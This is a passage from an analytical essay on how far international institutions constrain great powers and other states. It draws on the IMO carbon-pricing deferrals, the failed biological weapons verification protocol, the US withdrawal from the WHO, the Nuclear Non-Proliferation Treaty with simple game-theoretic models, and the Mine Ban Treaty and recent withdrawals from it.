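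The adoption vote never took place because on 17 October delegates agreed, by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions, to Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn the meeting for a year. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some states that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay. According to Lloyd's List, China supported the delay, most EU members voted against it, and Greece and Cyprus abstained.

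The voting rules helped the opponents. If 106 states had voted on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes, so opponents could have blocked it with 36. The adjournment needed 54 votes and passed, so more states voted for delay than would have been needed to defeat the framework, though some of them might not have voted against adoption. Some delegates told Argus that outside pressure explained the adjournment better than concerns about the framework's text did, while others saw it as a vote against adoption.

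On the day of the vote, UCL researchers called the changed positions evidence that the American threats had worked, in a statement carried by India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. Their more careful *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions* (2025), published a week later, calls American and Saudi pressure central but finds the full set of causes hard to disentangle. The later judgement seems better, because China is large enough to withstand most American threats, so its move from approval to delay probably had other causes too. But a campaign this public and specific probably moved at least some of the smaller trading states.

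### The second deferral

Support recovered during 2026. At a spring meeting, 59 states accepted the original framework as the basis for further work (UCL, *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*). In September, 38 of the countries that spoke wanted to keep carbon pricing at the centre of the framework and 17 opposed it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). Speaking at a technical meeting is less risky than casting a recorded vote after a threat of sanctions, so these numbers may overstate how many votes supporters could have won.

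E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* describes an American effort to end the framework permanently rather than just delay it again. The United States proposed replacing the framework with a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel.

On 4 December 2026 governments put off the decision again by not reconvening the adjourned session, so no vote took place. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision that damaged unity would make it harder to write guidelines and check compliance later, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). His argument has some merit, since a rule for ships depends on many flag states and ports to enforce it. But the supporters' reluctance to win narrowly gave the opponents much of what they wanted without their having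 to assemble another majority.

Delegates instead agreed to work from a new outline, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The outline replaces the two targets with a single one that splits in two at an unspecified later date, and gives no figures for either. A shipping company that missed its target could also comply by investing in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the common fund, and could earn a return on the investment. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind this idea.

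Dominguez stressed that the outline "is not agreed text" (The Shipping Tribune, *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*). A working group will discuss it from 31 March to 6 April 2027, before a one-day committee session on 8 April. The committee meets again from 11 to 14 October and could resume the adjourned session on 15 October. Rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than first planned, with 2030 as the first year of compliance.

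The opponents have not defeated the framework, and ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu may take its case to the International Court of Justice. But delay itself benefits oil exporters, because large ships last about 25 years and owners are ordering new ones now without knowing whether they will ever have to pay for their emissions.

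### A verification protocol for biological weapons

One government's refusal decided the outcome in a case much closer to extinction-level risk. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of germ weapons, but it includes no means of checking compliance. From 1995, a negotiating group open to all members tried to add some through a protocol. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have made routine visits to some of them, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach.

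In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that no redrafting would fix it. His government thought that inspectors were unlikely to catch a determined cheat and that their visits could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed.

The technical objection had some merit. Inspectors of chemical weapons can look for tonnes of material, but a state can grow a biological weapon from a small sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also use. The same would be true of an engineered pathogen today. Still, inspections can deter some cheating without catching all of it. The United States also had particular reasons to oppose inspections of its own sites. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including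 one that had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

Other members could have concluded a protocol among themselves but chose not to, largely because they thought a verification system that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry was hardly worth its cost. In this case, one great power's refusal reduced the benefit of the rule for everyone else. When the United States proposed in December 2001 to end the group's mandate altogether, others would not agree, and the conference adjourned for a year. The mandate formally survives because abolishing it would also take consensus.

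For two decades members mostly exchanged information and held expert meetings. In 2022 they created a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. The American position changed, at least in public, in September 2025, when President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. The working group still missed its end-of-2025 target for agreeing on a package of measures, and as of late 2026 the convention has no verification system. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027, but any member can block agreement there, so the American change removes only one obstacle.

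### The American exit from the World Health Organization

A great power can withdraw from an existing institution, as the United States did from the World Health Organization (WHO). President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States had supplied about a sixth of the WHO's money and left with roughly $260 million in dues unpaid.

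The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. It also lost routine cooperation with American health agencies. For pandemic risk, that may matter more than the lost money, because those agencies are among the best in the world at detecting and identifying new diseases.

The organisation kept almost all of its other members, though Argentina announced that it would leave too. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent, and China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Revised health regulations, which created a new level of pandemic alert, took effect for most states in September 2025, two months after the United States formally rejected them.

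The WHO's members also finished the pandemic agreement without the United States. In May 2025 it passed in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it the next day. The agreement is weaker without the United States because its plan for sharing vaccines and drugs depends on manufacturers, many of the most important of which are American.

But the agreement has moved slowly since then because of a different disagreement, over how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. Governments left this question, the most disputed part of the agreement, for a separate annex. Developing countries want guaranteed access to the resulting vaccines, while countries with large drug industries resist firm obligations. No state can sign the agreement before members adopt the annex, and 60 states must ratify the agreement before it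 takes effect. It is not yet in force in late 2026, and an American return would not by itself settle the disagreement.

### Why new rules are easier to stop

Blocking a new rule is generally easier than dismantling an old one. The United States and its allies needed one procedural vote to stall the Net-Zero Framework, but they would need two thirds of the votes to repeal MARPOL's existing limits on sulphur in ships' fuel. American refusal ended the negotiations on a biological weapons protocol, but the existing ban on the weapons survived. The United States gave up its vote and influence at the WHO, which shrank but kept working.

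The hurdles that make a rule hard to adopt usually make it hard to remove too. For example, the panel of experts that monitored Security Council sanctions on North Korea had to be renewed every year, and it closed after Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. Russia could not end the sanctions themselves by veto, because lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, which lacks the UN's authority.

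Supporters of a rule therefore have reason to act early, before a great power has much to lose, and to avoid expiry dates. These steps help less against a great power that stays in an old treaty and secretly breaks it, as the Soviet Union did.

A great power also usually needs allies to block a rule by vote. The United States cast only one of the 57 votes for delay at the IMO, but it was joined by a coalition of oil exporters that had their own reasons to oppose a carbon price. It had no comparable coalition on Jerusalem or the pandemic agreement and could not prevent adoption. It would also need allies to block global AI rules in any forum that decides by majority vote.

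A great power can block rules most easily on some of the gravest risks. The Conference on Disarmament and the review conferences on nuclear and biological weapons all work by consensus, so one country can block a rule there without persuading any other. Supporters can take the text to another forum, as they did with the nuclear test ban in 1996, but the great power can still refuse to join.

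## How institutions constrain most other states

Most states can rarely block a rule, or break it and live with the consequences, as great powers often can. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers the best evidence of how much this limits them. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens have the money and skill to build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review of the arguments by the Washington think tank CSIS.

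The small number of nuclear-armed states doesn't by itself show that the treaty worked, because many other states may never have wanted a bomb. Defenders of the treaty need to show that it changed what some governments did. Sceptics can accept that it did and still credit the great powers, which wrote the treaty and supplied most of its rewards and punishments.

### The bargain and its inspectors

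The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament.

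Inspectors check whether the non-nuclear members keep their promise, but nobody verifies progress on disarmament. Verdier (2008) observes in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the two superpowers never kept their side of the bargain. Out of frustration, many of the other members later negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether.

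Each non-nuclear member must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors then audit the records, measure the material, install seals and cameras, and take samples. They mainly look for missing material, and the agency treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb.

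For two decades inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, so undeclared work could go unnoticed. Iraq, a member in good standing, employed about seven thousand people on a secret weapons programme for nearly a decade. Coalition forces found the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The agency's board then decided that inspectors had to check for undeclared material too. An Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, gives them more information and access in the countries that accept it, and 133 had done so by 2021. Even so, the agency largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

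When inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the government to explain it. If the answers don't satisfy them, the agency's director general reports to its board of 35 member states. The board can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote, with no veto, and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can demand cooperation, impose sanctions or authorise force, but any permanent member can veto these measures.

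The process is slow. An exile group revealed secret Iranian sites in August 2002, and inspectors described the programme in detail from 2003. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The inspectors' reports mattered because they gave governments that distrusted American intelligence a separate source. The agency earned some of these governments' trust by disagreeing with Washington about Iraq, where UN inspectors found no evidence of active weapons programmes in early 2003, although the United States still invaded.

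### Verdier's three groups of states

Verdier explains the treaty as a purchase in which the founding nuclear powers act as a single buyer of other states' right to build a bomb. How much they must offer a state depends mostly on its local rivalries. Brazil, for example, worried far more about an Argentine bomb than a North Korean one.

Let *z* be what a bomb would be worth to a state against its rival, and *k* the cost of building it. The founders offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. The state joins if

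*a* ≥ *z* − *k* − *d*

This is the participation condition again, with *z* − *k* as what a state gives up by joining and *d* as what it loses by staying out. If a bomb is worth 7 to a state after the cost of building it, and the state loses 2 by staying out, the founders must offer it at least 5 to join.

A state might also join, collect the reward and cheat. Let *s* be the punishment for cheating and *q* the chance of cheating unnoticed. A member keeps its promise if

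(1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *k*

The left side is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what a state loses if caught cheating, which is the reward plus the punishment. With a reward of 5 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the punishment has to be at least 9. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent, a punishment of about 2.8 is enough. A harsher penalty for staying out brings in reluctant states that would otherwise have refused to join, so the founders also need a harsher punishment for cheating.

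The founders must also choose between one treaty for everyone and separate deals. A treaty offers all its members the same terms, so terms generous enough for the most reluctant member give the others more than they need. Separate deals avoid this, but each requires its own negotiation. Suppose ten states need rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each negotiation costs 3. A single treaty that satisfied all ten would cost 103, and ten separate deals would cost 85. A treaty that satisfied the first four, plus separate deals with the other six, would cost 82. Deals with the last two states would cost 12 and 13, including negotiation. If the founders value each state's restraint at 11, they leave those two out, as long as punishing them costs little.

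Verdier argues that the founders treated real countries in roughly this way.

| Cost of giving up the bomb | What the founders did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offered the treaty alone | Mexico, Senegal, Morocco, Sweden |
| Middling | Added security guarantees, aid or specific threats | Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Ukraine |
| High | Left them out and restricted nuclear trade | India, Pakistan, Israel |

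Sweden had a weapons programme until 1972. In 1963 its prime minister told the United States that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly, and that its choice would depend on whether West Germany got one. A treaty that also bound West Germany therefore gave Sweden much of what it wanted. South Korea needed more persuasion. It had arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, but gave it up after the United States threatened to cut off supplies for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country.

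To test the model, Verdier studied how quickly 157 countries ratified the treaty. Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than similar countries without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the rate by 71 per cent, except in the Rio Pact, an alliance of American states whose members ratified more slowly than others. Verdier could not readily explain that exception.

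Verdier also found that countries joined the treaty at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when exporters of nuclear technology had stopped coordinating their controls. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and others joined after exporters tightened those controls in the early 1990s. The timing fits the model, but the Cold War had also just ended, elected governments had replaced military rule in Argentina and Brazil, and South Africa was dismantling apartheid. Verdier's test also measures who joined the treaty rather than who gave up a weapon because of it.

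If the model is right, the treaty depends on great powers to a different degree in each group. Mexico or Senegal would probably have stayed non-nuclear for much less than the founders offered. South Korea and Taiwan needed protection that few states besides the superpowers could supply. For the states left out, the strength of the penalty depended on the great powers' willingness to impose it, and great powers often put other aims first. When the United States needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of the objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted in Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*).

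### Coe and Vaynman's account of superpower collusion

Verdier leaves out the relations between the founders, although the two most powerful were bitter rivals. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) puts that rivalry at the centre of its own game-theoretic model.

Many states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one with many, and they will give up the bomb as long as they expect others to do the same. A few states want the bomb regardless. Somebody has to stop them, because if they get it, their neighbours may change their minds about giving it up.

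Neither superpower wants to restrain its allies alone. Coercing an ally takes resources and strains the alliance, and a superpower that restrained its own allies while its rival let others arm would end up worse off. So the two collude and share the burden of coercion. They can manage this only because most states comply willingly. If coercing one state takes 5 units of resources and the superpowers will commit 30 between them, they can coerce six determined states but not twenty. Willing compliance also depends on coercion, since a government that gives up the bomb expects somebody to stop its neighbour from building one.

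Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear allies had caused. France had become a difficult member of NATO, and China had split from the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in one of the reviews that Maddux and Macdonald contributed to. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about a West German bomb, and that the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach it, which made it riskier to share control of nuclear weapons with allies. Either way, the superpowers supported the treaty because it served their interests.

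The NPT gives the counterargument only limited support. It shows that a rule can bind most states while exempting the strongest, but not that a rule can bind those states against the great powers' wishes. In Coe and Vaynman's model, widespread restraint is impossible without collusion between the superpowers. This is close to the sceptics' position, though the superpowers could not have succeeded either if most states had refused.

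The treaty has since outlasted the conditions that the model describes. CSIS points out that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and that members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. This suggests that members had other reasons to keep it. But the period was also favourable, because the United States had no equal and Russia often cooperated. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy partly to the country's military and economic power and its weight in civilian nuclear energy. The policy also rested on agreement at home, which made American promises credible for decades. The treaty's success so far does not yet show that it can last without these favourable conditions.

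China before 1992 is a closer test of whether a rule can work when a major power rejects it. China stayed outside the treaty for 22 years and in the 1960s openly criticised it as a superpower monopoly, yet more than a hundred states joined. But China's absence also did damage. Many Western officials and researchers say that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s.

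### Has the treaty changed what states do?

Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) summarizes 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The paper is also the most careful attempt so far to deal with the selection effect.

Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year from 1970 to 2000, given what researchers could observe about it. They then matched similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing them in a given year was almost six times as high for non-members (6.65 per cent) as for members (1.14 per cent).

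CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer yet, but doubts that any statistical method can settle the question. For example, three NPT members might have no nuclear weapons for different reasons. One never wanted them. Another did, but joined under pressure from its allies and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In the third, a new leader wants the bomb but fears the alarm that expelling inspectors would cause. The treaty has restrained only the last two, yet all three look the same in the data. All three governments also have reason to say they never wanted a bomb.

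Matching can only adjust for factors that researchers observe, and governments hide their nuclear ambitions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. Reclassifying a handful of cases can also change a result, because few countries have ever built a bomb and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended.

The estimate therefore supports the view that the treaty reduced proliferation, but the exact ratio deserves little weight. The estimate also can't separate the treaty's effect from the effect of superpower support, since both superpowers backed the treaty for most of the period. Even a perfect estimate for those years would not show how well the treaty would work if a great power turned against it.

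Case histories provide a little evidence that inspections constrain states. Inspections exposed much of what North Korea and Iran were hiding, and the International Atomic Energy Agency verified the dismantling of Libya's nuclear weapons programme after 2003. No state has built a bomb while its facilities were under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's full inspections. Inspections may also deter governments from starting a programme, but such deterrence leaves almost no evidence.

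### Evidence from other treaties

The NPT may be unusual. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on treaties of all kinds. They went through 24,096 records from 11 databases, according to the study leader's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 quantitative studies, of which 82 reported enough detail for statistical pooling. These covered 53 treaties, the researchers told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work?*.

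Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with some studies associating it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

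Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This finding does not fit well with the view of institutionalists such as Keohane and Martin, who expect information to change behaviour. Verdier's second inequality suggests a reason. Detection deters a state only if getting caught has consequences for it, and under many treaties the consequences are very small.

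The average can't be assumed to hold for every treaty, because the 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence and researchers study some kinds far more than others. To compare different outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues converted them into Z-statistics, which rise with the number of observations as well as the size of the effect, so the pooled result doesn't measure how large the treaties' effects were. Treaties with penalties may also differ from other treaties in ways unrelated to the penalties.

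The finding on enforcement is still consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument that deep treaties need stronger enforcement than shallow ones. It fits less well with the view of the scholars they criticised, who blamed most violations on vague treaty language, governments' limited capacity, and uncontrollable social or economic changes.

By the same argument, the NPT's high rate of compliance is weak evidence of its strength. Most members had no weapons programme and no prospect of one, so complying required almost nothing of them. It was far harder for South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine, which faced dangerous neighbours. Their restraint is much better evidence that a demanding rule can hold than the compliance of a hundred others, but it was mostly the result of American pressure and promises.

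### North Korea

North Korea is the only state that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built nuclear weapons. It joined in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Within months, inspectors found evidence that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994, then collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

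The warning system worked, but governments did not act on the warning in time. The IAEA's board referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test. China, North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, did not want to risk the country's collapse. China and Russia later voted for much harsher sanctions, including bans in 2017 on most of North Korea's main exports, but by then it already had nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads.

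North Korea is neither rich nor a great power, but it could accept the loss from defying the rule because it had little foreign trade to lose and a powerful neighbour that would not let it fail. Its artillery could also hit Seoul, which made an attack on its reactors very dangerous.

### Iran

For years Iran looked like a better example of constraint. The Security Council passed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, with Russian and Chinese votes. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its uranium enrichment and closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 per cent that weapons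 normally use.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors left the country. Some returned in August, but in November the agency reported that it still could not verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

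Britain, France and Germany restored the old UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Russia and China could not veto this, because under the 2015 nuclear deal the sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But both powers declared the step invalid and refused to recognise it, and without their cooperation the sanctions are much weaker than those of 2010. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that used to sustain the whole nonproliferation system.

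Supporters of the attacks can argue that force succeeded where years of diplomacy had failed, because the bombs badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. The attacks may also have frightened other governments that were considering a secret programme. But although the attacks made cheating more dangerous, they also made it easier to hide. In the earlier example, raising the punishment from 9 to 20 would not deter a cheat if the chance of detection fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Governments will also notice that Iran was bombed while it was still a member with inspectors on its territory, whereas nobody has attacked North Korea since it left and armed itself.

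### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. UN News (2026) reported that the 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without consensus on a final declaration. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, had produced four drafts. The previous two review conferences had also failed.

The main obstacle was a paragraph about Iran's non-compliance, which also stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States had insisted on references to Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Viet then asked members to agree at least on a better review process. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China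 and Iran blocked that as well.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). That may be too strong, because the treaty's obligations remain in force without a final declaration. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, also judges that members' rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong, but that they have done too little to act on it.

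The split among the great powers is probably more serious than the missing declaration. In Coe and Vaynman's model, most states give up the bomb partly because they expect the strongest powers to stop the few that don't. The United States, Russia and China could not agree in New York on what to say about Iran, and they were already divided over whether UN sanctions against it were still in force.

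## Rules made without the great powers

The superpowers wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did much to enforce it, so its record can't show how a rule fares without them. Since the 1990s, groups of middle powers and campaigners have concluded several treaties that the United States, China and Russia all refused to join. The best known are the ban on antipersonnel landmines, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, and the ban on nuclear weapons.

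### Bower's theory

The political scientist Adam Bower makes the fullest case for such treaties in his 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*. He studied the landmine treaty and the criminal court and found that both had substantially changed how states behave, though to different degrees. Bower is a constructivist, meaning he thinks shared ideas about proper conduct shape what governments want as well as how they pursue it. Under the participation condition, a treaty works by changing what a state stands to gain or lose. Bower thinks a treaty can also change what governments regard as acceptable.

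Treaty members start by accepting a clear rule, keeping it and expecting explanations from anyone who breaks it. Bower, in *Norm development without the great powers* (2012), calls this a "community of obligation". States outside the treaty then come under pressure too, because the new rule builds on older ones they already accept. A government that agrees that armies must spare civilians can't easily dismiss a ban on a weapon that mostly kills civilians, such as mines. It has to explain why its own mines are different, and may make a concession, such as promising to use them in only one place. Critics can then hold it to that promise. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Bower thinks non-members make a treaty more influential simply by having to respond to it.

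If this is right, negotiators who can't have both strict rules and great-power membership should choose the strict rules. Bower defends that choice in the 2012 study, a doctoral dissertation. A strict treaty can gain members later, but a loophole added to win over a great power is very hard to remove.

The theory could become as hard to refute as the acquiescence argument, because researchers who look for a treaty's influence will nearly always find traces of it. A non-member may also avoid a weapon only because its army has no use for it. The best evidence is therefore restraint that a government's own generals opposed, or that lasted after the weapon became useful again.

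| Treaty | In force since | Members | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | 162 in late 2026 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | 2002 | About 125 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021 | 74 in late 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

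Britain and France belong to the landmine treaty and the court but reject the nuclear ban.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or comes near it, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s, governments discussed mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons that worked by consensus, so the states that used mines most could block a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got around this. At the end of a conference of 50 states in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to return in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

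The United States joined the final negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula and one for systems that scatter antipersonnel and anti-tank mines together. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. But it made little effort to dissuade other countries from joining, and it later became the largest funder of mine clearance. The treaty is therefore better evidence about rules that great powers stay out of than about rules they fight.

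Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their mined land within ten. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign that pushed for the ban, 94 members had finished destroying their stockpiles by 2025, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its deadline in 2010, and both still hold stocks. Global Rift reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

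Some members would probably have scrapped old mines without the treaty, but Finland's decision is hard to explain that way. Its army relied on mines to defend a long border with Russia, and the country stayed out of the treaty until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines. No great power had forced it to, so this is good evidence that the treaty could lead a member to give up weapons it relied on.

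### American policy on mines

The United States never joined, but its policy moved towards the treaty and away from it several times.

| Date | President | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Stopped exports of antipersonnel mines |
| 2014 | Obama | Gave up new production, and use outside Korea |
| January 2020 | Trump | Allowed production and use for future conflicts |
| June 2022 | Biden | Gave up use outside Korea again |
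| November 2024 | Biden | Approved mines for Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump | Removed all geographic limits on use |

The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes the 2014 and 2020 policy changes, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) describes the 2022 change. For most of this period, American forces behaved much as treaty members' forces did. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the United States produced no new mines and used mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The 2014 and 2022 policies also ruled out the use, outside Korea, of the mixed systems that American negotiators had tried to protect in 1997. This is the closest any of these treaties has come to making a great power give up something it had openly tried to keep.

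It is still weak evidence, because the United States spent those years fighting insurgents and much weaker armies, against which mines were of little use. Its policy changed when it began to prepare for stronger enemies. American officials said they were sending mines to Ukraine because of Russia's advance there, according to *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024). A year later, the Pentagon justified its new policy partly by saying that it might have to fight "numerically superior" forces (Department of War, 2025). Under the interim rules, regional commanders decide when to use mines, and the military keeps every mine that still works safely.

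The new policy still limits American forces to mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that disables them if that fails. Part of this requirement comes from a 1996 protocol on mines, a weaker agreement that the United States did join. It is the main treaty rule that still limits American mines, which counts somewhat against Bower's preference for strict treaties without the great powers. But the policy applies the 30-day limit to mines laid by hand as well as those dropped from the air, which is more than the protocol requires, and the wider stigma may be part of the reason.

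In March 2026 American aircraft apparently scattered mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz. Photographs showed only anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). But the Gator system that drops them can also carry antipersonnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether it had used those too. If American commanders left out antipersonnel mines even though their own rules now allowed them, some of the old restraint has survived the change in policy, but the photographs alone can't establish whether they did.

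Other non-members have shown less restraint. Landmine Monitor reports that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022 and that Myanmar's army has used more of them in the past two years. Twelve states, including China, have not ruled out making them, though only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be doing so in 2025. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Most of the increase came from Syria, where people were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. The casualty figures are weak evidence of whether members obey the treaty, since armed groups not bound by any treaty lay many of the mines.

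### The withdrawals since 2025

The withdrawals of five members are harder for Bower's theory to explain. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearing charity MAG, calls these the first withdrawals from the treaty to take effect. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

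The participation condition explains these exits well. Suppose a state gains 3 from membership and would lose 4 in reputation by leaving. If it loses 2 by doing without mines in peacetime, it is 1 better off staying and would be 4 worse off leaving. If the threat of invasion raises the loss from doing without mines to 8, staying makes it 5 worse off and leaving only 4, so it leaves. The stigma on mines is as strong as before, but the state now values mines more than the membership and reputation it gives up.

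Russia also weakened the treaty without taking any step against it. A great power that stays outside a treaty can lead its neighbours to leave it by using the banned weapon or by making them expect an invasion.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Instead, Ukraine declared the treaty suspended in July 2025. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they could not make Ukraine comply, and Landmine Monitor found growing signs that Ukraine was using mines.

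Bower's defenders can point out that the five states gave notice, waited the required six months and explained themselves publicly, which governments don't bother to do for a rule that means nothing to them. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, and Lebanon, which Israel invaded in 2024, has since joined. But the remaining members did little to penalise the states that left. Their joint report expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild. A community of obligation depends on its members being willing to criticise their allies, and many of the remaining members are in NATO with the states that left.

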